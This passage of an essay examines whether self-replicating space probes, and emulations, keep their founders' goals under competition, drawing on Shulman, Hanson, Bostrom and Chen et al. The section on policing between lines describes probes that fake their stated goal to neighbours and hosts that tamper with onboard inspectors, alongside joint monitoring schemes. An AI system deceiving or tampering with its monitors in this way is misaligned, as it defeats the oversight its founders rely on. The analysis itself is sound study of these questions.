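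Until then, the Eudaimonians' goal requires little more than the memory to store it. Since memory is a small part of a probe's mass, Shulman suggests that the extra instruction might slow a probe by only a trillionth. At that rate, when the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four light days. Chance differences in the distances between stars would affect their relative progress far more.

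Robin Hanson agreed in a comment on the post, with two conditions. A group ends up with a large share of the resources only if it starts with a large share of the frontier and competes as hard as everyone else until its stars have fallen too far behind to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

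Shulman's argument also depends on the race ending. It does end, because the universe is expanding and probes can reach only the galaxies within a few billion light years. If the supply of unclaimed galaxies were endless, a lag of even a trillionth of the distance travelled would be too much. After a trillion trillion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them.

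More generally, if a line gives up a fraction c of its offspring in each generation for the sake of its goal, a line that gives up nothing leads it after n generations by

lead = 1/(1 − c)ⁿ.

| Offspring given up for the goal | Lead after 37 generations | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 37 parts in a trillion | 1 part in a billion | 1 part in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 per cent | 2.7 to one | 22,000 to one |
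| 1 in 100 | 45 per cent | 23,000 to one | Over 10⁴³ to one |

At the largest ratios, the slower line has vanished from the frontier. A goal that reduces a probe's offspring by one in 100 would survive an expansion made in a few long flights, but not one made in thousands of short hops.

Whether a line can keep a goal without falling far behind therefore depends on whether the goal can wait. A planet will usually still be there in a million years, so surveyors can put off their surveys. But founders might want each system surveyed before the probe mines it. If that adds ten years to a cycle of 110, a line that skips the survey outnumbers one that doesn't by about ten to one after 37 doublings. The goal of leaving living planets undisturbed cannot wait, because it restricts the expansion itself. If one system in 100 has life and the probes must pass it by, they lose about one offspring in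 100, as in the last row of the table.

Shulman's argument relies on what Joe Carlsmith calls the "strategy-stealing assumption", that whatever one group does to gain resources, groups with other goals can do too. The assumption fails for goals that forbid some of the most effective ways to gain resources. Carlsmith, who gave a talk in July 2025 on whether good values can compete, considers this kind of problem deeper than the waste caused by conflict.

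Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied Shulman's argument to economic competition on Earth, in a comment that Remmelt Ellen quotes. He was discussing a "production web", a network of automated companies that keeps producing whether or not people benefit. He pointed out that a company in such a network that produces only as a means to something else does as well as one that values production above everything else. He also argued that preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, even over cosmological time, in response to the objection that groups who save less must lose to groups who invest everything.

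Christiano thought competition was more likely to do harm through a space race with insecure property rights, or through a war between blocs that save at different rates, so he wanted people to think about treaties that would prevent these. Shulman's Eudaimonians also lose much of the advantage of waiting if a Locust can seize their star in the meantime.

### Copies that act as one body

Shulman's 2010 paper gives another reason to expect little harmful competition between copies. He calls a group of related brain emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Such a group could save a copy at its most productive moment, run a fresh one from that state for each short task, then delete it. Deleting copies before they could change would also keep their values the same. He expects superorganisms to outcompete emulations that each insist on surviving.

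A probe that cared only about the surveys would likewise let another variant dismantle it for parts if that produced more surveys. This assumes that copies have roughly the same beliefs as well as the same values. Emulations in one data centre could exchange information every hour, but two probes that have worked at different stars for a century may disagree about whether dismantling one of them would help. They could settle such disputes with a rule fixed before launch, for example that the probe already at a star keeps it.

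Unity also makes a group more dangerous to outsiders. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other but would lose 90 per cent of its own members in the retaliation. A war would be a disaster for individuals who value their own survival. A superorganism could replace its losses with hardware captured from the enemy, so its members would see those losses as no worse than ordinary deletion. Probes that never fought one another might therefore be readier to fight probes with a different goal.

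### Colonists sorted by speed

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked what kind of colonists would be at the front of a long-running expansion. In his model, colonists send out "seeds" that land at stars, build up industry and launch more seeds. He assumes that colonists' values differ or come to differ, that each colony makes its own decisions, that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, and that technology stays the same. Under these assumptions, the colonists who can sustain the highest average speed are at the front.

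A line of probes can spread faster if each colony launches earlier, with fewer seeds. Suppose a flight of ten light years takes 100 years, one seed in 16 survives it, and the number of seeds a colony can launch starts at one and doubles every five years. A colony that waits 40 years launches 256 seeds, of which 16 survive. A colony that waits 20 years launches 16, of which one survives. The line with the shorter wait doesn't grow in number, but it moves ten light years every 120 years, while the other line takes 140. After 1,000 light years it is 2,000 years ahead, and every star it reaches is unoccupied.

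Hanson shows that colonists would leave sooner and sooner as long as more than one seed per colony survives on average, because those who leave sooner can pull ahead. At a stable leading edge, an average of exactly one seed per colony survives.

Tougher seeds would spread for a similar reason. If a trillion plain seeds must be launched for one to arrive, and a new design halves the risk per light year, a million of the new seeds are enough. Colonists would therefore use up to a million times as many resources to make each one.

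Hanson assumes that colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry after the frontier and use only the resources they can quickly turn into seeds. He compares the wave of colonists to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks, and suggests that such a wave could have passed our solar system without touching it. This would be a bad outcome for founders who wanted something done at each star, because nobody would stay to do it.

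Eudaimonians would behave exactly as Hanson's colonists do until they fell behind the frontier, when their instructions would tell them to stop racing. Hanson's result therefore predicts how probes at the frontier act, but not what they ultimately want. It predicts wasted stars behind the frontier only if the probes there still want to catch up.

Selection in the model also requires colonists to differ, and probes launched as identical copies would differ only through redesign. Hanson lists omissions from the model, including property rights, coordination between colonies and drift in what colonists want. He considers the most serious to be the possibility of slower waves of colonists.

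Slower waves could matter a great deal to surveyors. A wave moving at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed covers about half the volume in the same time, because 0.79³ is about 0.49. Probes that spent longer at each star might follow the faster ones and find most of the starlight and planets still there.

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* says it is almost trivially true that expansion selects for values that favour expansion, but that the strength of this effect is uncertain. It also calls Shulman's argument "far from unassailable", though it accepts that many different goals give a civilisation reason to colonise space.

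### Abilities outsourced one by one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a slower way to lose a goal in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagined a society of minds running on computers, where anyone could stop doing arithmetic and buy it from a specialised program. Next they might hire a program to put their thoughts into words, and another to run their affairs. More efficient minds would outcompete those who kept doing everything themselves. Each step would look sensible to the person taking it, but eventually the economy might be enormously productive and contain nobody whose welfare mattered.

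A lineage of probes could gradually lose its general curiosity about planets and still reproduce very well. One generation might replace that curiosity with a checklist, which needs less computing power. Another might drop the rarely used items, and a later one might send the remaining questions to a small program that always returns "nothing unusual".

Bostrom's scenario assumes that a mind can be divided into separate functions, that specialised programs perform each of them with fewer resources, and that those who don't adopt these programs are at a competitive disadvantage. If everything that serves the goal takes up 5 per cent of a probe's resources, a lineage that discards all of it gains at most about 5 per cent, however many steps it takes. Compounded over 37 generations, that would still give it a lead of almost seven to one. A lineage that discards only a stored instruction gains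 almost nothing.

A probe therefore gains the most by discarding abilities that take many resources but don't help it reproduce, such as a large telescope it never uses to find its next star. Shulman's Eudaimonians avoid this pressure by not building the telescope until the race is over. Until then, they need to keep only its design and the intention to build it.

Forrest, the correspondent whom Ellen consulted, denied that an intention of this kind could require so few resources. He argued that if the founders specified it well enough to work, it would require more, and competition would remove it. But a probe that finds and mines planets must already understand what planets are. An instruction to survey them can use that understanding, so it requires few additional resources. Forrest's objection is stronger for goals such as human happiness, which a probe has no other reason to understand.

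### Which traits would spread

Probes that change their designs on purpose would also differ in how they make changes, and their copies would inherit those differences too. Some lines would test each redesign longer than others, and some would permit changes that others forbid.

The effect of dropping a test depends on what the test detects. Suppose a cycle takes 50 years and a thorough test adds one. Without the test, one offspring in 20 fails to work, and with it only one in 1,000 fails. In the time the line that tests takes to complete 37 generations, the line that skips the test can complete almost 38. But its failures leave it with only about a quarter as many probes, so selection keeps the test.

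If a parent spends the same extra year checking whether its offspring still has the goal of surveying planets, a line that skips the check ends up ahead by about 1.7 to one, because offspring that fail it would have reproduced just as well as the others. Selection would therefore preserve the tests of whether an offspring works and slowly remove the tests of whether it keeps the goal. Founders could reduce the difference by using one test for both purposes, for instance by drawing the questions about the goal from simulations the parent has to run anyway.

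Shulman writes that competition among emulations could force everyone to adopt a software change that raises productivity, even if it also raises the risk of insanity or altered values. He has in mind a crowded market where anyone who falls behind cannot afford to keep running. Probes with unclaimed stars ahead of them are under less pressure, since a lineage that spreads more slowly still gets some stars, though fewer.

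Ellen fears that even one group could launch a flexible design that outgrew the rigid ones. If the rigid probes could not copy its advantage without giving up their founders' instructions, he argues, the result might be swarms that consume the galaxy. He does not estimate the advantage, and wonders in brackets whether there would be one.

Whether he is right depends mostly on what he says about copying. Suppose a free line finds a 1 per cent improvement in its growth per generation in each of its first ten generations, and none after that. After 37 generations it outnumbers a line that never changes by about 25 to one. If a cautious line receives each improvement by radio, checks it and adopts it two generations late, the free line's lead is only 22 per cent. The cautious line needs to copy only the improvements to the free line's furnaces, which have nothing to do with goals, and can ignore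 its other changes.

Radio also lets good designs spread without the habit of reckless redesign that produced them. When probes inherit everything from one parent, a line that redesigns recklessly keeps whatever good designs it finds, and recklessness spreads along with them. If lines can share designs by radio, careful probes can have the good ones too, and recklessness loses its advantage. Ellen's claim is strongest where cautious probes cannot adopt an improvement, either because the lines are out of contact or because the improvement is to drop the goal itself.

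### Policing between lines

Probes could also try to stop other lines from abandoning the goal. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, studied a related danger, probes that no longer recognise their relatives as "self" and use them as raw material. They adapted the equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. With x original probes and y predators,

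dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = Ay − γy + δxy + Bx.

Here α and A are the rates at which each kind multiplies by mining, β and δ measure the originals' losses and the predators' gains when the two meet, γ is the rate at which predators break down, and B is the rate at which originals turn into predators.

An earlier model left out Ay, so its predators lived only on other probes. They starved whenever prey became scarce, and both populations rose and fell in cycles. Chen and colleagues pointed out that predators could also mine asteroids. In their model, the predators never starve and the originals die out. This happens even if B is zero, so a single change was enough.

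The predators can win without being better miners than the originals. In one simulation, they grow at a net rate of 0.75 on mined material, compared with 0.99 for the originals. They win because their numbers keep rising until the originals lose more probes than they build.

Those equations, however, treat all the probes as if they were in one place, with no travel between stars. Because stars are light years apart, the originals could stay ahead of the predators by expanding faster, although the predators might still take every star behind the frontier.

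Chen and colleagues also consider a "kill code" that would shut a probe down if its design strayed too far from the original. They advise against it. If one change could affect both how a probe feeds and how it recognises relatives, it would be likelier to produce a predator that eats only relatives, and the total number of probes might stop growing. But they want as many probes as possible, and they count the predators' takeover as desirable. Founders with a goal would object for a different reason, which is that a mismatch with the original design does not show whether the goal has changed.

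Probes would find a changed goal much harder to detect than a changed design. A neighbour could identify a new type of engine by its exhaust, and predators would reveal themselves by attacking. But while the race continues, a faithful line that postpones its goal behaves like a line that has lost it. Shulman's strategy therefore hides the loss of a goal for the same reason that it lets a line keep one with little sacrifice. A suspicious probe could ask a neighbour for its goal file, but the neighbour could send the founders' file while acting on a different one.

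Onboard inspectors would be more reliable. Shulman proposes that groups that distrust each other form joint monitoring teams with copies from every group. A program whose code everyone can read protects the team from tampering. All members see the same data, and each has its own way to raise the alarm. Their messages are short and public so that nobody can hide information in them, and the teams regularly return to a saved state, forgetting any secrets they have seen. Lineages of probes could carry each other's inspectors in the same way if they exchanged them before separating. However, a host might still tamper with its inspector while traveling alone between stars for a century.

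Distance limits how well faithful probes could respond to a defector. If a line defects 100 light years from the nearest faithful probe, the news takes 100 years to arrive, and a response at a tenth of the speed of light takes another 1,000. A defector that doubles every 110 years has about 1,000 descendants by then. At ten light years, the news and the response take a total of 110 years, and the defector has doubled once. Policing is therefore practical in settled regions with many faithful neighbours, but much harder at the frontier.

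Defectors at the frontier could also keep moving outward. If they advance ten light years every 110 years, including stops to build, and the police cover the same distance in 100 years by not stopping, the police gain only ten years at each star. If the police started 100 light years behind and left when the news reached them 100 years later, they would have to fly 1,200 light years, taking 12,000 years, to catch the front. Radio warnings would overtake the defectors much sooner, but there are no faithful probes ahead of the frontier to receive them.

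A single defecting line can seriously harm the founders' goal if it can reach other probes and destroy them using few resources, or if it has a large advantage and starts near the frontier. If it only abandons surveying and becomes a trillionth faster, it stays about as rare as it was at the start. In an expansion that starts with a million probes, the founders would lose about a millionth of their surveys to one such line.

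Émile Torres, writing in Nautilus, is more pessimistic and argues from evolutionary biology and international relations theory that colonising space could raise the probability of human annihilation. The argument is about separated descendants of humanity, and it applies to probes to the extent that their goals also diverge.

Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, writes that the behaviour of colonists will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Shulman (2010) similarly expects emulations to seek a lasting agreement before dispersal in space makes it infeasible. A founder who builds every probe in the first wave can coordinate them at launch by giving them all the same inspectors and rules for dealing with defectors. A rival's probes would not follow those rules, so the founder's probes could rely only on their head start and whatever defences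 they could build.
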